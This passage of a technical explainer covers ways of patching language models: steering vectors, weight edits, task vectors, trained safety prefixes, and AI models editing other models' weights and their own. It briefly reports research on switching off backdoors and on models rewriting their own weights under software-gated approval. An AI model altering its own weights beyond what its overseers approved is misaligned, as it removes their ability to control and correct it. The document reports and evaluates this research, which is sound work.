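|---|---|---|---|
| $(3, 2)$ | $(3, 0)$ | $(3, 0)$ | $(3, -10)$ |
| $(3, 0)$ | $(3, -2)$ | $(3, 0)$ | $(3, 0)$ |
| $(3, -0.5)$ | $(3, -2.5)$ | $(3, 0)$ | $(3, 2.5)$ |

The second row shows the advantage of the weight edit. When the layer writes nothing along $u$, the edit does nothing, while the constant push still moves the output by 2. The third row shows the danger of a large $\alpha$. The layer was writing slightly against the habit, and the edit turns this into a strong push towards it.

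An overshoot like $\alpha = 6$ can still make sense, because other layers write along $u$ too. If six layers each contribute $a$, the stream carries $6a$. Removing the component from one layer leaves $5a$. Editing that layer with $\alpha = 6$ instead changes its contribution to $-5a$, which brings the total to zero if the other five contributions stay the same. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made an edit of this general kind to stop a small Qwen model from looping. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (ZhiW, 2026) shows that that edit amounts to steering along a fixed direction with a strength linear in the current activations.

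These identities are exact, but they cover only the down-projection, and they assume that its output enters the residual stream without rescaling. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, compare small changes anywhere in the gated MLP that Llama, Gemma and Qwen models use,

$$\text{GLU}(h) = W_d\,m, \qquad m = \phi(W_g h)\odot W_u h,$$

where $W_d$ is the down-projection, $\phi$ is a nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Shifting the input by $\Delta h$ changes the output through $W_g\Delta h$ and $W_u\Delta h$. Changing the weights has the same effect through $(\Delta W_g)h$ and $(\Delta W_u)h$, plus one extra term, $(\Delta W_d)m$. A push before the MLP has no counterpart to that term. A push after the MLP can supply it, so if a developer wants a vector that imitates an edit to the down-projection, that is where to add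 it.

Adila and colleagues steer later, after the whole block. In a Llama model, the MLP's output had 40% to 70% of the magnitude of the full block's output, depending on the layer, and the rest came from attention and the residual stream. Their method came, on average, within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning while training 0.04% as many parameters. But it learns a small function that computes a different adjustment for each activation, so this result doesn't apply to a single stored vector.

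Even this flexible steering can't do everything that a weight change can. Take a one-dimensional layer that computes $x + F(x)$ with $F(x) = \max(0, x)$. An input of $-1$ gives $-1$, and an input of 2 gives 4. An edit to the down-projection would rescale $F$, which can change the 4 but not the $-1$. Linear steering would multiply the layer's final output, which changes both by the same factor. Adila and colleagues trained the two kinds of change together, with a constraint that stopped them from learning the same thing, and gained up to 3.8% over either one alone.

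### Subtracting one model from another

A patch can also be the difference between two whole models. PAINT, which Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues introduced in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights* (2022), starts from an image model with weights $\theta_0$ and fine-tunes it on a task it does badly, which gives weights $\theta_1$. The patched model lies somewhere on the line between them:

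$$\theta_{\text{patched}} = \theta_0 + \lambda(\theta_1 - \theta_0), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

The developer tries several values of $\lambda$ and keeps one that does well on held-out examples of both the new task and the old ones. Researchers later called the difference $\theta_1 - \theta_0$ a "task vector" and also subtracted it to weaken a behaviour that fine-tuning had strengthened.

Applying a patch at partial strength can help because different behaviours change at different strengths. Suppose the model scores "two" 1 higher than "five" for the Tern 2, and 3 higher for the cheaper pump, whose warranty really is two years. Careless fine-tuning moves both gaps by 4, so both answers change. If the scores move in proportion to $\lambda$, a strength of 0.3 moves each gap by 1.2, which corrects the answer for the Tern 2 and leaves the other unchanged. If the cheaper pump's gap had been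 0.5, any $\lambda$ large enough to correct the Tern 2 answer would also have changed the cheaper pump's. The proportionality is an assumption, and it becomes less accurate as the weights move further.

Fine-tuning also teaches things that nobody asked for, such as the length and format of the sample answers. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* reduces this problem by training two copies, one towards the wanted behaviour ($\theta_+$) and one towards its opposite ($\theta_-$). Subtracting their changes gives

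$$(\theta_+ - \theta_0) - (\theta_- - \theta_0) = \theta_+ - \theta_-,$$

and whatever both copies learned alike tends to cancel. In experiments on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and on deliberately induced misbehaviour, this often carried over to new kinds of prompt better than activation steering did before general ability suffered. For "rest assured", the company would fine-tune one copy on plain answers and one on reassuring answers.

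A patch vector made by fine-tuning has one number for every weight the fine-tuning changed. For a 7B model, that can mean seven billion numbers, compared with 4,096 for a steering vector.

### Training a prefix

Arif and colleagues train a prefix of 50 vectors that the model can attend to at every later token. The prefix's influence therefore depends on the prompt, unlike a constant steering vector's.

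Training uses a second, safer model, but needs only the text it generates. The developer sets the prefix to the embeddings of a written instruction such as "Generate safe responses", which worked much better than starting from random numbers. In the first stage, the safer model answers a set of prompts, and gradient descent adjusts the prefix until the faulty model assigns high probability to those answers.

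The second stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of answers to the same prompt $x$: a safe one $y_w$ from the reference model and an unsafe one $y_l$ from the faulty model. For toxic language, Arif and colleagues kept a pair only if an automatic scorer rated the safe answer at 0.5 or lower and the gap between the two at more than 0.3. With $M$ for the faulty model and $M^{+}$ for the same model with the prefix, the loss for one pair is

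$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{M^{+}(y_w\mid x)}{M(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{M^{+}(y_l\mid x)}{M(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

The loss falls as the prefix makes the safe answer more likely relative to the unsafe one. Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$, set to 0.1, controls the strength of the preference. Both stages matter. After the first stage alone, the model preferred the safe answer in only about half of the pairs, no better than chance. The second stage alone made the text much less fluent. Training the toxicity prefix took 1,079 examples and about 1.7 GPU-hours.

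The main test used prompts chosen because they tend to lead to toxic continuations. Each model generated 25 continuations per prompt, and a prompt counted as a failure if any of them was toxic.

| Model | No patch | Written instruction | Learned prefix | Safer reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 99.2% | 83.1% | 12.5% | 46.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98.3% | 89.1% | 45.8% | 35.8% |
| Aya-23-8B | 96.7% | 90.3% | 12.5% | 16.7% |

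The prefix clearly worked better than the instruction, but how much better is less certain, because other tables in the same paper give failure rates of 18% and 43% for Llama-2-7B with its toxicity prefix. Fluency also got worse. For Llama-3-8B, perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under another model, rose from 8.0 to 14.4.

On 320 harmful requests, a separate prefix cut the share of unsafe answers from about 70% to zero in each of three models. This is strong evidence of reliability, but a model that refused every request would also score zero. The refusal rate on harmless requests is needed to show that the patch is narrow.

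A patch can score well on the gender-bias test and still damage the model's output. In Vicuna-7B, the prefix cut the share of generated sentences with gendered words from 31% to zero. But in the published samples, the patched model gave the same long continuation to a prompt about a friend who likes the colour gray and a prompt about a friend who likes collecting. The continuation describes someone who "is very social and outgoing". It avoids "he" and "she" but is unrelated to either prompt.

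Arif and colleagues also tried to combine the toxicity and bias prefixes in Llama-2-7B. Averaging the two sets of vectors brought the toxic failure rate back to 100%. Freezing the first prefix, training a second behind it and using both gave a rate of 83%, even though half of the second prefix's training data came from the toxicity task. The best combined result, 58%, came from training a single prefix on one fault and then on both. The toxicity prefix alone had a 43% failure rate in the same test. The heating company therefore shouldn't expect to store one patch per complaint and combine them as needed.

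### How often steering works

Most steering papers report results for only a few models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three published methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

Two of the methods compress the examples in a prompt into a vector. A "function vector" is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts that contain ten examples of a task. Da Silva and colleagues use "task vector" to mean an activation copied from a prompt with five examples, rather than a weight difference. The copied activation replaces the model's own activation on a new prompt. The 11 tasks included giving antonyms, past tenses and capital cities, and translating single words. The tests measured how much of the model's five-example accuracy the vector could recover when the prompt contained no examples.

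With the original settings, function vectors recovered 90% of the five-example accuracy in only 20% of the combinations of model and task. A search over layers, numbers of heads and strengths raised this to 52%. Task vectors reached 35% with the best layer for each combination. The 52% and 35% are generous because they count only the best result for each combination. Even with the threshold lowered to half of the five-example accuracy, function vectors succeeded in 76% of combinations and task vectors in 69%.

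The search also found evidence against the assumption behind function vectors, that a handful of attention heads carry the task. For capital cities in Mistral-7B v0.3, the vector had no effect until it combined 128 heads, about a tenth of the total, and it kept improving as heads were added, up to 512.

The third method, DoLa, compares the model's final predictions with those of an earlier layer to favour true answers. Da Silva and colleagues tested it on ten models. On one measure from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, DoLa raised Llama-7B's score from 26% to 32%. It made little or no difference to most of the other models, and Qwen2-72B's score fell from 44% to 39%.

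None of these tasks resembles removing a verbal tic, so the percentages don't predict how often a vector against "rest assured" would work. But they do show that a method that works on one model may need adjusting for the next. If the heating company moves to a new base model, it will have to rebuild the vector and search again for the right layer and strength. The study measured whether steering had the wanted effect, and a vector that passes that test can still change much else in the model's behaviour.

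### What a direction stands for

The linear representation hypothesis makes steering vectors look narrow. Under this hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in the activations, moving further along that direction gives more of the concept, and adding two directions gives both concepts. If this were always true, an engineer who found the plain style too blunt could scale the vector down.

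In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) built counterexamples in common language models. Hewitt trained a single vector $s$ and four strengths $c_1$ to $c_4$ so that adding $c_i s$ steered the model towards task $i$ alone. One task was to write in a negative tone. In a second experiment, two vectors each steered the model well towards their own task, and their sum steered it towards a third, unrelated task.

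This is less strange than it sounds, because the later layers are nonlinear. Three ordinary units that read the strength $c$ can compute

$$\max(0, c-1) - 2\max(0, c-2) + \max(0, c-3).$$

This sum is 1 at $c = 2$ and zero at every strength below 1 or above 3. Four such groups, each tuned to a different strength and writing in a different direction, would give four behaviours from one vector. The sum is only an illustration, and Hewitt's models may produce their behaviours some other way.

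Hewitt used gradient descent to find vectors that produce exactly this behaviour, so an average taken from real text might have fewer unexpected effects. Hewitt replies that such averages are no more natural, and that vectors found by gradient descent steer better. Still, the experiments show only that strange vectors exist, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may really be linear, so a vector built from 400 customer answers probably doesn't contain three other hidden tasks. But a test at one strength is weak evidence about another, and two vectors that each pass alone need a new test together. The developer therefore has good evidence that a patch is narrow only if the tests used the exact strength and layer at which it runs.

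A vector's label is also weak evidence of what the vector encodes. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla took steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B and broke them down with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that expresses an activation as a sum of a few learned features. If a vector encodes the concept it was made for, the matching feature should be among its largest components. That feature was in the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, no better than chance. The autoencoder's features may be poor matches for the concepts, and the study covers only one small model. Still, a vector can produce a behaviour without cleanly encoding the concept it is named after, and its other components may also affect the model.

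Work from Anthropic's fellows programme takes directions from a simpler source, single MLP neurons. Each neuron writes to the residual stream by adding a multiple of one fixed vector, its column of the down-projection. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used these columns as steering vectors in open-weight models, choosing neurons by what activates them and what they write. The columns steered behaviour about as well as trained methods, with no labelled examples. The companion study, *Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

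The 1% measures only what a neuron writes at one moment, so a single neuron may not be the narrowest patch available. The same neuron can write the same thing in unrelated contexts. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B adds the name "John" both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. A developer who rescales that neuron's column to correct one of these facts also disturbs the other.

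Steering with the column goes further because it removes the neuron's gate. The neuron normally writes only when the context activates it, while a steering vector writes on every token. *What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed*, from an anonymous website called the Neuron Persona Library, gives an idea of the results. It reports pushing each of Qwen3-8B's 442,368 MLP neurons up and then down, and asking the model "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, including a smallpox virus. The pushes were very large, starting at 1.25 times the typical size of the residual stream, and another language model labelled the replies without any human checks. Even so, changing only one neuron does not guarantee a small effect.

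A strong enough push in almost any direction changes what a model writes, so stopping a behaviour doesn't show that the vector targeted it. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off) in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters, using random directions as a comparison. A direction from a published detection method did no better than the random ones. One built from the trigger itself worked better, but a user who suspects a backdoor wouldn't know the trigger.

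Braun and colleagues found that steering vectors tend to lower a model's general performance, often by a lot, and that many papers either don't measure the drop or measure it in ways that understate it. Harabor and colleagues add that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss damage to written answers. This matters for the heating company, whose customers read whole paragraphs. A vector that removes "rest assured" may also worsen the assistant's explanation of how to bleed a radiator, even if the assistant still picks the right options on a science test.

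## What happened when AI models edited model weights themselves?

In the methods described so far, a person decides which texts to compare, which layer to change and how strong to make the change. In November 2026, several groups had a language model make those decisions. The best-known result is *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026), by four researchers at MIT's computer science and AI laboratory. They asked GPT-6 Astra to make a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics without using gradients. In this approach, which they call weight-space programming, a language model reasons about what the parts of a network compute and then changes the weights accordingly.

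In "thinking" mode, where it reasons at length before answering, Qwen3.5-0.8B tends to repeat the same few lines until it runs out of tokens. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 93% of its answers hit the limit of 32,768 tokens. Qwen's documentation warns of these loops, and ZhiW notes that the prompt given to Astra mentioned looping as a possible problem, so Astra had a strong hint about what was wrong but no hint about how to fix it.

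### How Astra found its edit

Astra worked in a Python session with Qwen's weights loaded. It could run Qwen up to 50 times, each time on a batch of practice problems or texts. The MIT team published the full logs, and Barry (2026) retraces the search in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*

Astra first wrote four pairs of short texts, each containing a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it. Astra ran all eight texts through Qwen, recorded the residual stream at one layer, and subtracted the average over the productive texts from the average over the looping ones. The difference, scaled to length 1, is the "loop direction" $u$. This is the usual way to compute a steering vector, and it took 15 minutes.

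Working out how to use $u$ took about eight hours. Astra applied the weight edit from the previous section, $W' = W - \alpha\,uu^{\top}W$, to the down-projections of layers 15 and 19 of 24. It tested different strengths $\alpha$ and numbers of columns on fresh batches of training problems.

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy on practice problems |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| Every column, $\alpha = 1$ | 33% |
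| Every column, $\alpha = 2$ | 43% |
| Every column, $\alpha = 3$ | 48% |
| Random direction instead of $u$ | 12.5% |
| 64 columns per layer, $\alpha = 6$ | 55% |

The random-direction control barely helped, so the gain did not come from just disturbing those two layers. For the final edit, Astra kept the 64 columns in each layer that wrote the most $u$ on looping text. At $\alpha = 6$, their contribution is reversed and five times as large. With 1,024 weights per column, the edit covers 131,072 weights, about 0.016% of the model.

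Franzen (2026), in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, reports that the run took 158 conversational turns, 80 Python runs and 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours of waiting through a service outage. The results come from the team's own documentation. GSM8K is a set of school-level word problems, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions.

| | Original Qwen3.5-0.8B | Edited model |
|---|---|---|
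| MATH-500 | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the token limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

Astra had practised only on mathematics, so the gain on IFEval means that the loops had been spoiling other tasks too.

Other people have run the published model and reproduced the result. It is less clear how reliably Astra would find such an edit again. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, points out that Astra made only one attempt at each budget of Qwen runs, and that more runs did not always help. Astra's edit raised IFEval to 49.0% with 10 runs, but only to 39.9% with 25. MATH-500 stayed below 15% at both budgets. Only the attempt with 50 runs stopped the loops.

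### Did the edit add any ability?

Takehi and colleagues write that the edit lets Qwen "finish answers it could already work out". They gave Astra the same task with Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops, and Gemma's MATH-500 score rose from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. This suggests that the Qwen edit removed an obstacle without adding skill. However, Gemma is a third of Qwen's size, and its edit may have failed for other reasons.

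Better evidence comes from a test with thinking mode off, which is how Qwen ships the model. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) describes the test, which an outside user posted to the MIT team's code repository. With the same token limit, the unedited model scored between 44.0% and 51.7%, depending on how one counts answers, and only 6 of its 2,000 answers ran out of tokens. So the model already had the ability, and turning thinking mode off recovers about as much of it as the edit does.

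The MIT team correctly replies that turning thinking off raises the score but "does not fix the weights", and a developer who needs thinking mode can't use the setting. The thinking-off score also fell to 30.0% with a limit of 8,000 tokens. But most developers would try a setting before editing the weights, and the sixfold gain in the headlines compares the edit with a mode that Qwen advises against for this model.

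The edit may also slightly worsen performance when there are no loops to fix. Novaknown reports that when Jonathan Coletti ran the edited model with thinking off, it scored 2.2 points lower on MATH-500 than the original, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.3 to −0.1. Its scores on GSM8K and IFEval were 1.4 and 1.7 points lower. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, also found a lower MATH-500 score with thinking off, 37.2% compared with 41.0% for the original, but slightly higher scores on GSM8K and a coding test. None of these three differences was clearly more than chance.

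### Is this "native" weight editing?

Takehi and colleagues say Astra edits weights "natively" and predict that models reasoning about weights will soon replace today's optimizers. Critics mostly accept the numbers but object to the word "natively".

Honnibal (2026) criticizes the MIT post in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* for presenting several different techniques as if they were one. Astra read raw weights without tools only for networks of 17,000 to 172,000 weights. In every experiment on a language model, it wrote Python programs, and for the headline result it could also run Qwen on 50 batches. Goedecke (2026) adds in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that a competent researcher would have followed the same steps, and that ordinary training remains the best way to update a model.

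ZhiW and colleagues at UC San Diego show that Astra's edit is a form of activation steering. This insight led them to a better edit, which keeps Astra's direction but uses a trained "sensing vector" instead of Astra's rule to set how strongly each token is pushed. Astra's short made-up texts gave a substantially more effective direction than Qwen's real outputs did.

The critics are right about the Qwen experiment. The case for native editing rests on a smaller experiment, in which Astra repaired a network that controls a simulated car. The car had to back up before jumping a ramp, and it had failed in all 256 test episodes. Astra saw the weights and one recorded failure, and had no tools. In a single reply it changed 3.5% of the weights, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes. Maier considers the measurement solid, but the experiment covered one task and one edit, on a network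 thousands of times smaller than Qwen. Astra also failed in all four attempts to identify a sycophantic version of Gemma from the weights alone.

For the heating company, the kind of fault matters more than the label. Looping is a habit, like saying "rest assured", and an engineer can write one text with the habit and one without it. None of these experiments had Astra correct a fact, such as the Tern 2's warranty.

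### Replacing the search with a linear program

Barry noticed that most of Astra's eight-hour search was a standard optimization problem. The edit to a layer is a rank-one update, $\Delta W = uv^{\top}$, where $v$ has one number per column, so at token $t$, with key $h_t$, it adds $(v\cdot h_t)\,u$ to the residual stream. The ideal $v$ pushes hard against $u$ on looping tokens and does almost nothing on productive ones:

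$$\begin{aligned}\min_v\ \sum_j |v_j| \quad \text{subject to}\quad & v\cdot h_t \le -\delta \ \text{ for looping tokens},\\ & |v\cdot h_t| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for productive tokens}.\end{aligned}$$

This is a linear program, which ordinary software can solve. Minimizing the sum of absolute values tends to set most entries of $v$ to exactly zero, so the solution also determines which columns to edit. On real data no $v$ meets every condition, and the program adds a penalty for each one that $v$ violates.

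A two-column example shows the trade-off. Let $\delta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and suppose the key is $(2, 1)$ on a looping token and $(0, 1)$ on a productive one. Then $v = (-0.5, 0)$ works and changes only one column. If the productive key is $(1, 1)$ instead, both tokens use the first column, and the best answer is $v = (-0.9, 0.8)$. The total change is more than three times as large because the second column must cancel most of the first column's effect on productive text.

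Barry labelled tokens in Qwen's own outputs and allowed eight columns per layer. Each solve took about a minute. Barry also tried finding the direction $u$ without Astra's help, by sorting the tokens with a simple repetition detector and taking the difference of the averages.

| | MATH-500 | IFEval | GSM8K | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.0% | 22.9% | 14.1% | 0 |
| Astra's edit | 50.9% | 61.9% | 68.2% | 130,188 |
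| Linear program, Astra's direction | 51.7% | 59.7% | 69.6% | 16,291 |
| Linear program, detector's direction | 47.8% | 60.4% | 65.4% | 16,271 |

The linear program does about as well as Astra while changing an eighth as many weights. Both versions still use the two layers Astra picked, so Barry has automated the longest part of the search but not all of it. The method also suits narrow changes because the developer lists what must stay the same. The heating company could remove "rest assured" by putting tokens from ordinary answers containing the phrase in the first group and tokens from customers' letters that it proofreads in the second.

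### How does ordinary fine-tuning compare?

Syed compared Astra's edit with training on the same model, which the MIT team had not done. Syed had Qwen answer MATH training problems with thinking off, kept 7,111 correct answers, and rewrote them in the thinking format. Syed then measured the gradient for each weight in a first pass over this data and trained only the weights with the largest gradients.

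With a limit of 4,096 tokens, training just 140 weights raised the MATH-500 score from 15.4% to 39.0%, and training 1,398 weights raised it to 42.9%. Training took 2 to 9 minutes on one GPU, and 50 examples worked nearly as well as the full set. A LoRA adapter that changed 409 million weights reached 41.0%, no better than training 1,398 weights.

Choosing the right weights mattered only for small edits. Training reached 16.3% with 1,398 weights in random positions and 43.4% with 139,750. Training can fix this fault using almost any set of weights as large as the one Astra edited, so Astra's edit is not especially small for this fault.

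The trained edits were a kind of steering vector. Changing a weight matrix normally can't add a constant vector to a layer's output, but Qwen has a few input channels that hardly vary. One in layer 2 averages −2.688 with a standard deviation of 0.067. If training changes that channel's column by $\Delta$, the layer's output shifts by about $-2.69\,\Delta$ at every token, as if the layer had a bias term. Of the 1,398 weights, 888 lay in four such columns in the first three layers. Syed also trained only those four columns, calculated the constant vector that each layer would add, and added the three vectors to the unedited model. With these vectors, the model scored 45.8% on 96 problems, compared with 42.7% for the trained edit and 11.5% for the original model.

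When Syed gave the models Astra's 32,768-token limit, Astra's edit scored highest. The scores below count only answers that were finished and correct.

| Edit | MATH-500 | Hit the limit | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's edit | 52.1% | 32.0% | 21,966 |
| Trained, 1,398 weights | 45.7% | 11.5% | 6,861 |
| Trained, 139,750 weights, half strength | 46.7% | 42.9% | 16,230 |
| Astra's edit plus the half-strength one | 62.2% | 8.2% | 11,523 |

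Astra's edit lets Qwen think for a long time. It leaves about a third of answers unfinished, but 76.8% of those it finishes are right. The trained edit of 1,398 weights finishes 87.6% of its answers, but only 52.2% of those are right. This is consistent with its training examples, which were written with thinking off and so trained the model to stop early. The trained edits scored higher than Astra's at every token limit up to 16,000. At 4,000 tokens, the scores were 39.5% and 6.7%.

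Combining the edits gained ten points over Astra's edit alone, whereas the safety prefixes of Arif and colleagues interfered with each other. The result again depended on strength. With the trained edit at full strength, the combination scored 49.7%, below Astra's edit alone. Syed compared three strengths on the test problems themselves, which slightly inflates the best score, but quarter strength also reached 59.8%.

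So for this fault, training used far fewer resources than Astra's search and worked nearly as well, or better when tokens were limited. The benefit did not extend to every task. On HumanEval, a coding test, the model with the larger trained edit finished 36 of 164 answers, compared with 61 for the original model, although the drop in its score could be due to chance.

### Models that edit themselves

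In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Qwen3.5-27B had access to its own weights. This setup removes the advantage in skill that a frontier model has when it edits a small one. The model could run code, test itself up to 20 times and read its own hidden states, but the software blocked gradients and optimizers.

In its first successful session, the model compared 20 of its answers that had finished with 20 that had run out of tokens. It removed 5% of the direction between them from two matrices in layer 8. Accuracy on 490 new problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%, a gain barely distinguishable from chance.

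In later sessions, the software tested each edit on practice problems hidden from the model before the model could submit it. The model withdrew in five of the first eight such sessions. Its best edit, from the eighth, gained 6.6 points. In every linear-attention layer, it added 0.5 to one bias that helps control how quickly the layer forgets earlier text. The change was very simple but not narrow, and like Astra's edit, it worked mainly by letting more answers finish.

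The researchers also asked the model to repair the copy of itself that they had disabled by corrupting eight rows of one down-projection. The model correctly located the fault when it found a weight in layer 30 that was 1,397 times the typical size for its matrix, but it capped every outlier in that matrix and in 19 others. Accuracy recovered to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Capping outliers only in the damaged matrix would have restored it to 55.0%, so the 19 unnecessary changes lowered accuracy by 22 points.

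Smaller models in the same family did badly. The 2B model made no edit, the 4B model withdrew its edits after every test went wrong, and the 9B model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The researchers conclude that the ability emerges with scale, but each smaller model had only one session on its own weights, so the exact size at which the ability appears is uncertain. The 9B result is a good reason not to let a model decide alone whether its edit is fit for use.

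In *Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026), software rather than the model chose which edits to keep. In each of five rounds, Qwen3.8-27B wrote eight candidate edits to itself. The software scored each edit on 500 hidden problems and merged the best one if it beat the current model. The resulting model then wrote the next round's edits. Accuracy on the hidden problems rose from 73.95% to 76.45%. On a separate test set not used to choose edits, accuracy rose less, from 76.30% to 77.75%.

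A gap like that is expected when the best of eight candidates is picked on the same problems each time, because the winner is partly the luckiest. The third round gained 0.10 points, or two more correct answers out of 2,000, and the fifth round produced no improvement. The process does leave a good record, because Zhang and Li store each accepted edit as a program and a low-rank matrix, which a person can inspect or remove regardless of the approval rules.

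### Modules that stay off until triggered

All of these edits are active on every prompt. In *Weight-Space Micromachines*, Papailiopoulos (2026) had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, build small modules that attach to a frozen model and do nothing until a trigger activates them. The agent ran a model and looked through its failures for ones that a simple module could fix. It wrote the module's weights, attached it, and kept it if scores went up.

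Unlike Astra's edit, these modules can add abilities. A calculator module raised accuracy on multiplying four- and five-digit numbers from near zero to 100%. With modules attached and no further training, Qwen3-0.6B-Base rose from 41% to 55% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and from 13% to 35% on IFEval. The agent chose its targets by reading the model's failures and kept whatever raised the scores, so the gains are weak evidence about tasks it wasn't working on.

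Until a module fires, the model's output is bit-for-bit identical to the original's. None of the edits to shared weights guarantees this. AlphaEdit comes closest, but it protects only a sample of keys. Removing the module restores the original model exactly, because the module sits beside the model's weights and doesn't alter them. This no longer holds if the developer then trains the model with the modules in place, since detaching them would leave a model that had learned to work with them. Papailiopoulos also trained a model this way, and it reached 80% on GSM8K, compared with 68% for the same training without modules.

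The hard part becomes getting the trigger right. One module, which refuses requests about mathematics, catches about 99% of them, but a trigger also has to avoid firing on other requests. A warranty module for the heating company would need to fire when a customer writes "how long is my Tern covered for?" but not when the same customer asks about the cheaper pump.

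## How does fine-tuning the last layer on samples work?

Writing a good trigger for a warranty module or computing a key and a value for ROME takes skill, but anyone at the heating company can write samples of the answers the assistant should have given. Gradient descent can then adjust the model until it gives those answers. Last-layer fine-tuning is the most restricted version of this method because it changes only the output matrix. In *VeFA*, Wang, Gu and Huang (2026) call the same procedure linear probing.

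Suppose the company writes 200 answers of about 60 tokens each. Some state the five-year term for the Tern 2, and the others answer ordinary questions without "rest assured". The company runs each question and answer through the model once and saves each answer token with the final vector $h$ from which the model predicts it. The earlier layers stay frozen, so these 12,000 vectors never change. In a model of width 4,096 they take up about 100 MB. Training then needs only the vectors, the tokens and the output matrix $W$.

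The company holds back 40 of the answers and stops training when the loss on them no longer falls. It should also monitor the model's responses to prompts unrelated to either fault. Wang and colleagues count a fine-tuned model as robust only if its score on every other dataset drops by no more than a small chosen amount, and the company could use that limit as a second stopping rule.

### Why fixed features make the problem convex

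Let $w_j$ be the row of $W$ for token $j$, and let $t$ be the wanted token. The loss for one sample token is

$$\mathcal{L}(W) = -\log p_t = \log\sum_j e^{w_j\cdot h} - w_t\cdot h.$$

The scores $w_j\cdot h$ are linear in $W$, so the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials is convex in $W$. Subtracting a linear term and summing the losses over all the sample tokens both preserve convexity, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) describes this step in classifiers as logistic regression on fixed features. There is no such guarantee for earlier layers, because nonlinear functions lie between their weights and the loss.

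Although the loss is convex, the matrix that training produces depends in practice on when training stops. With fewer sample vectors than dimensions, $W$ can usually fit every sample perfectly, and the loss then keeps falling as the weights grow and never reaches a minimum. In theory, gradient descent slowly turns $W$ towards the matrix that separates the samples by the widest margin. Hill and colleagues looked for this in image and text classifiers and found that the weights had not reached that matrix after ten times the usual number of steps.

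The argument also assumes that the model uses $W$ only to produce the scores. If the model also uses $W$ to embed input tokens, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as common, each update changes $h$ too, and the problem is no longer convex. A developer can avoid this by copying the matrix and training only the copy that produces the scores.

### What one training step does

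Write $p$ for the model's probabilities and $y$ for a vector with 1 at the wanted token and 0 elsewhere. Differentiating the loss with respect to the scores $z = Wh$ gives $p - y$. Since $z_i = \sum_j W_{ij}h_j$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial W} = (p-y)\,h^{\top}.$$

One step with learning rate $\eta$ is therefore a rank-one update, $W' = W - \eta(p-y)h^{\top}$. In another context, with final vector $h'$, the scores move by

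$$W'h' - Wh' = -\eta\,(p-y)\,(h\cdot h').$$

Take a vocabulary of three words, "two", "five" and "ten", and final vectors with two dimensions. Let $h = (1, 0)$ when the model is about to give the Tern 2's warranty, and $h' = (0.8, 0.6)$ for the cheaper pump, whose term really is two years. Let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The scores for the Tern 2 are $(2, 1, 0)$, which give probabilities of 67% for "two", 24% for "five" and 9% for "ten". The target answer is "five", so $p - y = (0.67, -0.76, 0.09)$. A step with $\eta = 1$ changes the scores to $(1.33, 1.76, -0.09)$, which makes "five" the most likely answer, at 55%.

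The overlap $h\cdot h'$ is 0.8, so the scores for the cheaper pump get 80% of the sample's shift and go from $(1.6, 0.8, 0)$ to $(1.07, 1.40, -0.07)$. Before fine-tuning, the model gave the right answer, "two", a probability of 61%. Now "five" is the most likely answer, at 51%. A context with the vector $(0, 1)$ has no overlap with the sample, so its scores don't change.

A ROME edit would also leak, but ROME measures overlap using the inverse covariance of ordinary keys. In the earlier example where the cheaper pump's key appeared three times in the covariance sample, that pump received only 0.38 of the Tern 2's shift. The same fraction here would leave the cheaper pump's scores at 1.34 for "two" and 1.09 for "five", so its answer would still be right. A plain gradient step has no such correction, so the amount that leaks doesn't depend on how common or important the other context is.

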